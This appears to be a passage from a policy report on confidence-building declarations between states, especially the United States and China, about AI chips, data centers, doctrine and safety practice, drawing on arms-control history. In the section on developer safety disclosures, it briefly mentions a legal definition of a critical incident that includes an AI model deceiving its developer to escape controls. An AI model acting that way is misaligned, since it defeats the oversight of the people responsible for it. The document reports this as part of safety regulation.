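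The exchange was supposed to reassure rivals, and its benefits at home, though real, don't do that. The forms can clear up honest confusion about a new laboratory. They offer very little protection against a government willing to lie, such as the Soviet Union, which was the member others most needed protection from.

The forms are also hard to improve. More detailed questions would make the answers more useful, but fewer states might submit them. States can also use new questions against each other in a dispute. Russia has proposed a form for military biological work that states carry out in other countries. In 2022 it accused the United States of supporting such work in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine denied. One of Shearer's interviewees wanted the information in principle but feared that governments would use it for disinformation.

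### How far does the comparison with AI go?

In both biology and AI, the same buildings can serve civilian and military purposes. A fermenter, the tank in which bacteria grow, can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley notes, drawing on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A data center can serve office workers or an army. Private companies own much of the equipment in both fields and would have similar reasons to resist inspectors. Daley lists commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls among the disputes that defeated the protocol. An AI exchange would face close equivalents of all three, since developers guard their methods, governments have secret military projects, and the United States restricts chip sales to China.

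Large AI sites are much easier to find than dangerous biology. The few maximum-containment laboratories are only a small part of the problem. In 2008, the United States alone had 1,362 registered laboratories at the next level down, level 3, which is slightly more than the highest estimate cited earlier for the number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. A level 3 laboratory can occupy a few rooms of a hospital or university, and it doesn't need its own substation. A list of large data centers would therefore be short enough for other governments to check, and satellite images would show many omissions.

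But finding a building doesn't establish what people do inside it. American satellite photographs of Stepnogorsk could not show what the factory was for. Data centers present the same problem, and their operators can switch from civilian to military work much faster than a factory can switch from vaccines to weapons.

Inspectors can count AI chips, but they rarely have anything as solid to count when they look for biological weapons. The best comparison is Iraq, where UN inspectors searched for biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. They could not count bacteria that Iraq might have grown and destroyed, so they traced the nutrients that bacteria need to grow. Iraq had imported about 39 tons of these nutrients, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for about 17 tons. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents. Some came from Al Hakam, a factory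 it had declared as an animal feed plant.

AI chips are a better input to trace than nutrients, because a chip that trains one model is still there to count afterward. But such accounting may require extensive access. In Iraq, the inspectors had powers that the UN Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and they still needed four years. No government would voluntarily give a rival similar powers over its AI industry.

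The shortage of readers should be less of a problem for AI declarations. Most BWC members have no particular reason to study the laboratories of 188 other countries. If the United States and China exchanged lists of data centers, each would have only one list to read, from the country whose AI worries it most, and would surely assign more than four people to read it.

The biggest difference is that the BWC bans a purpose, and no treaty does the same for AI. This would make some AI declarations easier to give honestly. The Soviet Union could not have described Stepnogorsk accurately without admitting a violation, whereas a state that declared a military data center today would be disclosing something legal. It might still refuse, to protect secrets or to avoid making the site a target.

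The lack of a ban would also make an AI declaration harder to interpret. When a BWC member finds that another has hidden a factory for weapons-grade anthrax, both know this breaks the treaty, and the member can complain to the Security Council. If the United States learned that a Chinese data center was training a model to find software flaws, it would have no agreed rule for judging the site. China could reply that the model was for repairing its own software, and that American companies train models to do the same.

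## What can statements about doctrine, safety practice and intended use add?

A state could declare every chip and data center it has without telling anyone what it intends to do with them. Governments have long tried to fill this gap with statements that explain how their armies plan to fight, describe how they keep dangerous technology under control, or promise not to use it in certain ways.

### Doctrine seminars

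For three weeks in early 1990, senior officers from 35 countries met in Vienna to discuss their military doctrines. A doctrine is an army's official account of its purpose and how it would fight, and officers train by it. The speakers included Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his Soviet counterpart, Mikhail Moiseyev.

The Warsaw Pact had announced in 1987 that its doctrine was purely defensive. Many people in NATO doubted this, because the Soviet forces in East Germany had so many tanks and so much river-crossing equipment, which are most useful for an attack. Then in December 1988 Gorbachev promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe by 1991, along with units trained for assault crossings. By the time of the seminar the withdrawal was under way and NATO could watch the trains leave, so Moiseyev was explaining a change that was already visible. It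 is hard to say how much his explanation added, but it would surely have been less convincing two years earlier.

The Vienna Document made these exchanges routine. It encourages states to hold more seminars, and since 1994 it has called on each state to provide a yearly statement on its defense policy, doctrine and plans for the size and equipment of its forces, with budget estimates for the next few years. Other states can compare one year's plans with the units declared the next, so they could ask a government that promised a smaller army and then added brigades to explain why.

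Statements about doctrine, safety practice and intended use don't stop a government from changing its mind or hiding its plans. OSCE states held another doctrine seminar in February 2021, and Russia invaded Ukraine a year later.

### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made a similar promise in June 1982.

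China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. People who believe this promise point out that for decades China had a small arsenal and apparently stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would make a surprise attack harder. Doubters reply that nobody can verify the promise. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional American attack on its territory, though the government called this his personal view. The arsenal has also grown, from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024 by the Pentagon's estimates. A larger arsenal doesn't contradict the promise, since it would also help China survive another country's first strike, but it removes one reason to believe it.

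NATO put little trust in the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Warsaw Pact had more tanks and expected to do well in a war without nuclear weapons, so Moscow gave up very little by making the promise. After German reunification, historians found East German military papers showing that the Pact's forces had rehearsed early nuclear strikes. Russia dropped the promise in November 1993, when its conventional forces had weakened and it had more reason to want the option.

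The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, partly because it wanted Moscow to fear a nuclear response to a tank attack. Its refusal probably revealed more about American plans than the Soviet no-first-use promise revealed about Soviet ones.

### What Biden, Trump and Xi said

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first joint statement of this kind about AI when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting.

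The statement covers the decision itself but not the steps before it. An AI system could still analyze the radar signals, judge that an attack was coming and recommend a response. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is broader because it requires a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

The commitment was easy to make, since hardly any leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, but it does rule out launching missiles without human approval. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that automated much of the process of launching its missiles if an American strike had killed its leaders. Most accounts say that a few officers in a bunker would still have had to approve the launch. A government that feared such a strike could be tempted to automate that approval as well.

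The second statement is vaguer and has a weaker source. After the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026, Bessent described the understanding on military AI in a television interview. AsiaOne quotes three versions from the same interview, in which "SI" means AI:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
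- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack by a thousand drones, which then choose their own targets. The first rule would forbid this if choosing a target is a military decision. The second depends on whether the attack is "major", a word that Bessent did not define. The third would allow it, because a human launched the operation.

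A statement that humans will be "involved" is also weak, because humans can be involved throughout and still fail to prevent a mistake. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, recount that the ship's combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew kept to the first reading. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, but he trusted the Vincennes' system more than his own judgment and said nothing.

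China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to always keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Xi had already used the phrase about human control in Washington in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows.

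Trump's account was less specific than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi favored some minimum safeguards but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the morning of the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

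The September agreements have a much firmer basis than the Shenzhen understanding because both governments announced them, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The White House wrote in a fact sheet that the dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). By early December neither government had published an equivalent text for the Shenzhen understanding.

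### Earlier lists of measures

Researchers had proposed confidence-building measures for AI several years before these meetings. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested talks between armed forces, more openness about how they test AI, visible markings on autonomous vehicles, areas these vehicles would stay out of, and strict human control of nuclear launches. They also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for ships and aircraft that met on or over the open ocean.

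In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop for people from AI companies, universities and research institutes. Shoker and colleagues list the measures it produced: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of AI systems, labels for AI-generated content, joint attempts to find a model's weaknesses, table-top exercises, and shared datasets and tests.

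The workshop's participants recognized that a hotline only works if someone answers. In February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The participants also couldn't settle what would count as an AI incident, a question the American and Chinese governments still had not publicly answered three years later.

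The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) went further and asked governments to assess ten proposals, some with two versions. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* describes the May 2024 workshop, where delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored each from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for how much good it would do.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
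|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how lawyers review AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Agree on a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

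The most acceptable measure requires a state only to write a document about itself, and Puscas points out that national strategies do not by themselves build trust between adversaries. The measure with the highest impact score would require states to agree with one another, and it was rated less acceptable. Military talks scored well on both acceptability and impact. The differences are small, though, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently.

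Very few of these measures involve counting. None of UNIDIR's ten does, and on the Berkeley list only the shared tests and the system descriptions would normally contain numbers about what an AI can do. This is not good evidence that counts are useless, because the researchers were mostly trying to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. Knowing how many chips a rival owns doesn't help an officer work out why the rival's drone has just turned toward his ship. UNIDIR did not ask the delegates about declaring chips or data centers, so the survey doesn't show whether states would accept that.

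Horowitz and Scharre warned of the problem that counts are meant to address. As military strength moves into software, they wrote, governments may find it harder to judge who is stronger, and may miscalculate. But they added that AI could also improve intelligence analysis enough to make military power easier to judge.

### What developers publish about safety

AI companies already publish a good deal about how they manage risk, some of it because the law requires it. A state could pass these documents on to other governments, or those governments could read the public ones themselves.

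| Rules | Who follows them | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers, by law | A safety framework, reviewed yearly, and a report with each new model | Incident reports, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk | Full frameworks, model reports, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
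| G7 reporting framework | Volunteers | Answers to a common questionnaire | Nothing |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Companies that offer such services to the Chinese public | The names of registered services | Security assessments |
| China's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | Volunteers | Suggested danger levels and tests | Nothing |

California requires a developer's safety framework to explain how the developer decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it responds to that danger, and how it protects the weights from theft. Under the European code, developers provide similar information, but most of it goes to the European Commission in confidence. About twenty organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered the G7 questionnaire in its first round in 2025.

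The official Chinese assessments deal mostly with what chatbots tell the public, including on political subjects. The Chinese framework in the last row is closer to the Western ones and covers hacking, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published it in July 2025.

Incident reports would probably be the most useful of these items to a foreign government. California's legal definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, if this raises the risk of catastrophe. American and Chinese officials could borrow such definitions for their incident channel. They might also want to know how well the other side's companies protect their model weights, since both governments fear what terrorists could do with a stolen model. But the details would help thieves, and California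 allows companies to black out anything that would endanger security.

A company's promise to hold back a dangerous model is also useful if it is precise enough for others to notice when the company breaks it, but general assurances about thorough testing are too vague for that.

Outsiders may struggle to confirm even the precise claims. Shoker and colleagues explain that published documents often describe a model before its final safety training, while the public gets the finished version. They recommend joint testing to support the documents.

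The larger gap is that almost none of this covers armed forces. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and China's 2023 rules don't apply to AI that isn't offered to the public. These documents could show Washington how careful a Chinese company is, which affects the risk of accidents and theft, but not what the Chinese army has instructed its AI systems to do.

### Are words too cheap?

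The obvious objection to all these statements is that a government with bad intentions would make them too. The same objection applies to a declaration that a state has not crossed a threshold.

A promise tells others more when a dishonest government would hesitate to make it. Suppose that a government would gain g by making a promise and secretly breaking it. It has a probability q of getting caught, and getting caught would cost it c. The false promise is worthwhile if

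g > q × c.

If g is 10 and c is 40, a dishonest government would rather stay silent only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 25 percent. For a vague promise about secret software, the chance may be close to zero. If it is half a percent, even a cost of 1,000 would deter little, because the expected loss is only 5, which is less than g.

A statement is therefore more convincing if it is specific, because nobody can prove that a state has broken a vague promise. It is also more convincing if other states can observe something connected with the promise, and if breaking it would harm the state that made it. In 1997 the American political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of loss that a government can take on. It can accept a loss in advance, as Gorbachev did when he gave up tank divisions, or it can arrange to suffer one later if it breaks its word, for example by making the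 promise in public.

By these standards the examples rank roughly as follows, with the strongest first:

| Statement | Specific? | Costly? | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev's promised withdrawal, 1988 | Yes, with numbers and a date | Yes, and mostly paid in advance | Yes |
| Vienna Document defense plans | Fairly | Somewhat | Partly, in the next year's declarations |
| China's no-first-use promise | Yes | Yes, if broken | Partly, through how it stores its warheads |
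| A safety framework under Californian law | It varies | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Partly, by staff and regulators |
| Soviet no-first-use promise | Yes | Little, while the Pact had more tanks | Partly, and the signs were bad |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Only about the final decision | Little | No |
| The Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | No | Very little | No |

The middle of the ranking is debatable. A million dollars is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but public embarrassment could cost it much more. China's promise could rank higher or lower depending on how heavily one weighs the new missiles.

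Statements can be useful even without inspections or penalties for lying, as long as neither side has a reason to deceive the other. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, ships use agreed signals to tell each other what they are about to do. A captain who wants to avoid a collision gains nothing by sending the wrong signal, so the other captain can believe him. Markings on autonomous vehicles could work the same way in peacetime. But a government would have far more reason to lie about whether it planned a surprise attack.

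Washington and Beijing could strengthen the Shenzhen understanding by publishing an agreed text, defining a "major" operation and naming the rank of the officer who must approve one. They could also invite each other to watch an exercise. Observers would see an officer give the order. They could not tell whether she would have the time or information to refuse in a real war, or whether the software could run without her.

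### Should the two governments aim higher?

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argued at Brookings in July 2026 that the United States and China should attempt no more than an exchange of practices for now. Technical experts would meet regularly to compare how they test models for hacking and weapons risks, prevent dangerous errors in critical infrastructure, and keep models inside safe environments. Agreed red lines could come later, once the two sides trusted each other more. MacCarthy and Schonander offer the 2024 nuclear statement as a possible model because neither government's restraint depended on the other's. Each government already wanted the policy, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

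Each side can mostly believe such modest statements from the other, because both have their own reasons to keep terrorists away from dangerous models and to stop their own models from escaping. But a government that declares only what it would do anyway reveals little about cases where its interests conflict with its rival's, such as a war over Taiwan.

Two critics whose views MacCarthy and Schonander discuss want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks one goal should be safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a way to manage crises, with red lines on AI in cyber operations, biological risks, military escalation and model theft. In September the two governments agreed to a channel for incidents, which is part of what Triolo wanted, but they announced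 no red lines.

McGuire and Triolo have the better argument about what would reassure a rival, since a state's acceptance of a limit it dislikes is better evidence of its intentions than a shared preference, but MacCarthy and Schonander are more convincing about what the governments will accept. Trump spoke out against strong AI regulation on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, BigGo Finance reports, and his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days earlier.

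## When does disclosure reassure, and when does it expose or alarm?

A government may refuse to prove a true statement. In the 1990s Iraq told the United Nations that it had given up its weapons of mass destruction, and by 1996 it had suspended the programs, though it hoped to restart them later. It still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected Saddam from assassination, so anyone who searched it for weapons would learn how it guarded him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

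Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Most senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was. Coe and Vaynman favor research that rejects Saddam's explanation, but on either account he refused access because of what it would have revealed.

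### How much openness does an agreement need?

Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem explains why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state could build a new weapon in secret and the other wants to be sure that it isn't doing so. If future gains count about as much as present ones, the first state will keep its word when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

The right side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is what the state can expect to lose. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the other side can withdraw once it discovers the cheating. It discovers the cheating if the effort succeeds, because the state then reveals its new weapon, or if monitors notice the effort first, which has probability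 τ.

Suppose G is 100, S is 20, k is 1, and a secret effort has a 5 percent chance of success in each period. The monitors then need at least a 16 percent chance of noticing it. If the chance of success doubles to 10 percent, they need at least a 39 percent chance. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring, which is a problem for AI.

Closer monitoring makes violations easier to detect, but it also reveals more about everything else at the site. At some point the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather use the information than keep the agreement. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 30 percent chance of detection, an agreement that requires no more than that is possible, but one that requires a higher chance is not. Goodwill in the negotiations would not change this, because any access that satisfied the monitoring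 state would endanger the inspected state.

A declaration is less demanding when it sets no limits, because a state that only reports its data centers has no cap to violate. But other governments still want proof that the report is true, and that proof can expose secrets.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods whose arms races, by their estimate, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, but checking limits on armies and aircraft required inspectors. Britain objected because inspectors would see how few supplies it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and its ministers feared that the French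 would stop believing the promise if they learned of the shortage.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can get around the problem. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized it could not accept them in its own factories. The final version let each side keep inspectors outside one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

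The theory explains these cases well, but Coe and Vaynman chose cases with good records of what officials feared, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can cite espionage instead. The theory describes one obstacle to arms control well, but it probably explains less fully why arms control is rare.

### Where does AI fit?

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, later studied why some technologies are harder to control than others, using two measures. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. When the uses are hard to tell apart, monitors need more access. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and ordinary industry use the technology. If they use it for many things, each inspection is likely to reveal unrelated secrets.

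| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles in silos | Warships, tanks |
| Hard to tell apart | Uranium enrichment | Biotechnology, modern satellites, hacking tools |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. They found that states had reached almost no agreements on technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would reveal other military secrets. The main exception was the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections. It is just as hard to tell whether enriched uranium is for military or civilian use, but an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, so governments have let inspectors in.

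They expect AI to end up in the bottom right corner, and they suggest that states regulate behavior instead of capabilities. This prediction is sensible for a ban on military AI, but a declaration may require much less, and chips, data centers and weights differ a good deal from one another.

| | Can an inspector tell military from civilian use? | What else would the inspector learn? |
|---|---|---|
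| Chips | No, but a count of all chips doesn't require it | How large the computing industry is and how well export controls work |
| Data centers | Sometimes, if the army has its own | Who the customers are, where the bottlenecks are and how quickly the state could mobilize |
| Weights | No, because one file can do both kinds of work | How to reproduce the model, if the inspector can copy the file |

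Chips are the easiest of the three to open to inspection, because an inspector can count them in a rack without learning what they are running. Weights are the hardest, because an inspector with full access could leave with what the host most wants to protect.

A technology's place in the first table can also change. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because both countries launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s missiles were in silos and the largest space rockets looked different, so each country could tell them apart by satellite. States could similarly keep military AI work in separate buildings, which would make commercial data centers safer to inspect. Separate buildings would also show an enemy what to bomb, and satellite images could not confirm that the army had stopped renting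 chips elsewhere.

### Capabilities that work only in secret

Some capabilities lose their value when others find out about them. In May 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, justified breaking off relations with Moscow by reading decoded Soviet telegrams to Parliament. The Soviet Union then switched to codes that British codebreakers could not read, and Britain lost a source of intelligence.

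But a capability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses this problem using the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it. *Conceal or Reveal?*, also by Green and Long, concludes that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it, so that losing it would matter less, and if the rival may not be able to counter it.

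A state can also reveal only part of a capability. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses several American aircraft to show how governments choose what to reveal and when. When the US Air Force presented one of them, the B-2 stealth bomber, to invited guests in November 1988, it kept them in front of the aircraft so that they could not study the rear of the wing. Journalists from *Aviation Week* hired a small plane and photographed the bomber from above.

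Other countries may also copy a capability once they know it exists. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate how much this risk of diffusion should worry a state considering disclosure. For AI the risk is high, because knowing that a method works can save a competitor months of trying things that don't.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, according to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

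In late July, Anthropic had been much more open. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details helped researchers without helping thieves. In December, by contrast, people were still relying on the algorithms in question.

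The December disclosure had several audiences, and they had reason to react differently.

The statement was fairly useful to banks, software companies and government offices, which needed to know that they should change their systems. It said that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, and that Anthropic and OpenAI would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. It did not say which of their current systems were most at risk.

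When officials disclose a threat but withhold the details, people have to judge the danger from how it is described. On 2 December the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting widely used security systems. *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems* (Simons, 2026) reports that the government called the threat "significant". Three days later the companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public. Both statements could be true of a weakness that would take years to exploit, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

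Foreign governments learned something more worrying, that the companies had told Washington first. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American communications, also breaks foreign codes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the AI companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the subject in private since the summer. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the NSA had spent those months reading Chinese messages, and could not tell from the statement because the companies withheld the dates of their discoveries.

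Codebreakers everywhere also learned that the weaknesses exist, are mathematical, and can be found with AI. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that the administration asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether all the companies did.

Under Green and Long's conditions, an intelligence agency that wanted to use these weaknesses should have kept quiet, because the countermeasure was already public and another weakness of the same kind might be hard to find. The announcement makes sense because it was mainly meant to persuade people to adopt the countermeasure. The companies also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States do this research, so the secret might not have lasted.

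Whether outsiders could have checked the claim without learning the method depends on how complete the attack was. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full attack is very easy to confirm, because anyone can check that it recovers secret keys. A foreign government could create a test key, send only the public half and wait for the secret half. Receiving it would prove the ability while revealing little about the method. But VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption and only thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. For a partial advance like this, the usual evidence is a mathematical proof, which would reveal the method.

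### Leaders and laggards

The effect of a disclosure can also depend on who is ahead. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defense secretary, said in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Satellite photographs had shown that Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were empty. The speech reassured America's allies and made Soviet threats over Berlin less frightening. Khrushchev also learned from it that Washington knew how weak he was, and the next year he tried to narrow the gap by sending missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much the speech influenced that decision.

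An American declaration about AI might persuade Beijing that a confrontation would be unwise, or that China must catch up whatever the consequences. Alarming a rival is not always harmful, since Anthropic's announcement about Mythos in April seems to have helped restart talks between the two governments.

A state that is behind has reasons to stay silent, as Britain did in the 1930s. If China declared few chips, Washington could conclude that its export controls were working and keep them. If China declared many, Washington could conclude that chips were getting past the controls and tighten them. Either way, Beijing would gain little from an honest declaration unless it got something in return.

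A laggard may still want to exchange information, because it would learn how far behind it is. Daley argues that the leader's attitude depends on how long it expects to stay ahead. If a lead of a few months will soon disappear, both sides benefit from warnings about each other's advances. If the leader thinks a large lead could give it a lasting and decisive advantage, a warning only gives the rival time to respond. Some people in Washington believe this about AI, and they would be right to see an exchange as a sacrifice.

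### Why demands for proof can grow

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, though they disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

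Neither figure came from a calculation of how many inspections would be enough. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and five were secret tests. Inspecting three tremors at random would give a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting seven would give a 55 percent chance. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would be 6 and 14 percent. Governments could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about whether seven inspections were adequate.

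Daley uses the episode to argue that fear of spying and demands for proof can feed each other. His argument is easier to follow with an example:

1. Washington asks for hourly records of the electricity used by a Chinese data center, to check that it is not training an undeclared model.
2. Chinese officials worry that the records would reveal how often their developers run experiments and how often the equipment fails. They offer monthly totals instead.
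3. American analysts cannot rule out a secret training run from monthly totals. Opponents of the agreement in Congress say that this makes it worthless and insist on inspectors inside the building.
4. Chinese security officials, who disliked the hourly records, dislike the inspectors even more.

Better technology may not help, because a program that finds secret training runs in electricity data can also find other things in it, and an agency can store the data until it has a better program. The inspected state therefore has to think about what its records might reveal in ten years. As with the journalists' flight over the B-2, a disclosure that looks harmless can become revealing once someone combines it with another source.

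Daley's argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the feedback is, and negotiators can reverse it. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they did so by replacing a demand for access everywhere with a narrower check that both sides could accept. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force, uses much of their work. Daley wants similar joint trials for AI, but with much shorter cycles because the technology is changing too fast for a twenty-year effort.

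### Six ways to check what chips are doing

Engineers hope to break the feedback by building checks that reveal only the answer to an agreed question. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of such checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They focus on computing jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and want most of the layers to work even if the state being checked attempts deception.

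| Layer | What it could show | What could stay secret | What is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code ran, on which model and data | The code, model and data, if the analysis is confidential | Designs that both sides trust; some existing chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | The traffic, if a sealed device reports only mismatches | Vetted taps and software to interpret what they record |
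| Power meters and other sensors, with partial reruns | Whether declared jobs account for all the chips' work | The job's contents, if the rerun takes place on jointly guarded machines | Sensors, tamper-proof cases and tests for faked code or data |
| Whistleblower programs | Orders to hide a project | Anything outside the narrow questions that staff may report on | Protection from the state; nobody knows how many people would come forward |
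| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Subjects that the two sides agree to exclude | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and undeclared projects | Whatever the state manages to protect | It exists already, but others may not trust its findings |

In the third layer, a developer's computers regularly save the model's weights during training, along with a record of the code and data used. The developer gives the monitors a digital fingerprint of each saved file, so that it can't change the files later unnoticed. The monitors pick some stretches of the training run at random, repeat them on a small cluster that both sides guard, and check that the results match. Power meters at the data center show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did.

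Suppose a developer has divided its run into 1,000 equal stretches and falsified 5 percent of them. If the monitors repeat 60 stretches, they have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one falsified stretch. Repeating them takes 6 percent of the original computing power, or 600 chips to keep pace with a run on 10,000. If the developer has falsified only 1 percent, the chance falls to about 45 percent.

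Every step has difficulties. Two chips can give slightly different answers to the same long calculation because they round numbers in a different order. A dishonest developer could write code that looks like ordinary training but also does something else. The jointly guarded cluster would hold a copy of the model, so the host would have to be very sure that only the result could leave.

Baker and colleagues think that any one of the six layers could eventually be enough alone, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified. But they based this on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and many of the devices do not exist yet. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, although they would probably work less well in countries where whistleblowers risk long prison sentences.

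#### What has anyone demonstrated?

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a lot if the monitors may ask many questions. Suppose they know a training run took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and may ask whether it exceeded any figure they choose. If each question halves the range on a logarithmic scale, they can find the size of the run to within a factor of two after four questions. States could prevent this by agreeing on the questions in advance.

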